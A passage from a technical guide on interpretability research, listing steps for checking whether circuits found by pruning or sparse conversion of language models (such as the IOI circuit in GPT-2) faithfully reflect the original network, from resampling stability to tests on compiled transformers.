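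2. Repeat the search with several seeds and resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples before anyone calls a circuit stable. If the edges differ between runs, test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. Circuits that have different edges but agree everywhere may describe one computation, and the edges found in most runs are the safest to interpret. Circuits that agree on the pruning prompts and disagree elsewhere, like Drori's, have captured different rules. Stability alone is not enough, because a search can find the same shortcut every time. The test should also keep only the edges in the circuit. Keeping every outgoing edge from its nodes raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

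3. Test inputs outside the pruning set. The most useful inputs are those on which possible shortcuts give different answers, such as two names of the same gender, both orders of names, or deeper nesting. Compare the converted network with the original's actual answers, not with the right ones. A circuit fails if it makes mistakes the original doesn't, and also if it gets right what the original gets wrong. Senthil Kumar tested this with a condensed circuit's confidence, which predicted many of the original model's errors.

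4. Compare internal activations. Run the original and the converted network on the same inputs and plot each remaining unit's activation in one against the other. For attention heads, Friedman and colleagues compare the two patterns by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each pattern from their midpoint. A constant shift may be harmless. A unit that distinguishes questions only after pruning is not, and neither is a head that has lost the attention pattern it had in the original. With a sparse student, the bridges have to translate the activations before the comparison.

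5. Leave some of the other parts on. Start with random subsets, then use an adversarial search with a limit on how finely it can adjust to each input. A circuit fails this test if its answers are right with everything else off but fall apart when some supposedly irrelevant parts come back. It is also worth removing the circuit's own edges, both one at a time and in pairs. Senthil Kumar found that pairs revealed dependencies that single removals missed, and a 13-edge circuit has only 78 pairs to test.

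6. Carry interventions back to the original. Change one part of the converted network, record how the answer changes, and make the corresponding change in the original. A large effect in the converted network and a small one in the original means that the original depends less on that part or has another route to the answer. This happened when Senthil Kumar replaced the subject-inhibition signal in the condensed IOI circuit and in GPT-2. The steering experiments with bridges are a version of this test, which is most informative when the change comes early in the circuit. Changes of the same size in random directions show how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.

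7. Try the method on networks whose structure is known, such as transformers compiled from programs. This tests the method instead of a particular circuit, so one careful study can serve many later users. The failure to look for is a conversion that gives the right outputs from the wrong parts. *Sparse Transformer* provides an example in a language model whose MLP layers use only eight neurons at a time. Researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of these layers and checked whether their features matched the layer's real neurons. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised squared error of only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between a real neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.71, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. The autoencoder did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.47. Networks with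 known structure are usually small or unusually tidy, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on an ordinary dense network, while one that succeeds may still fail there.
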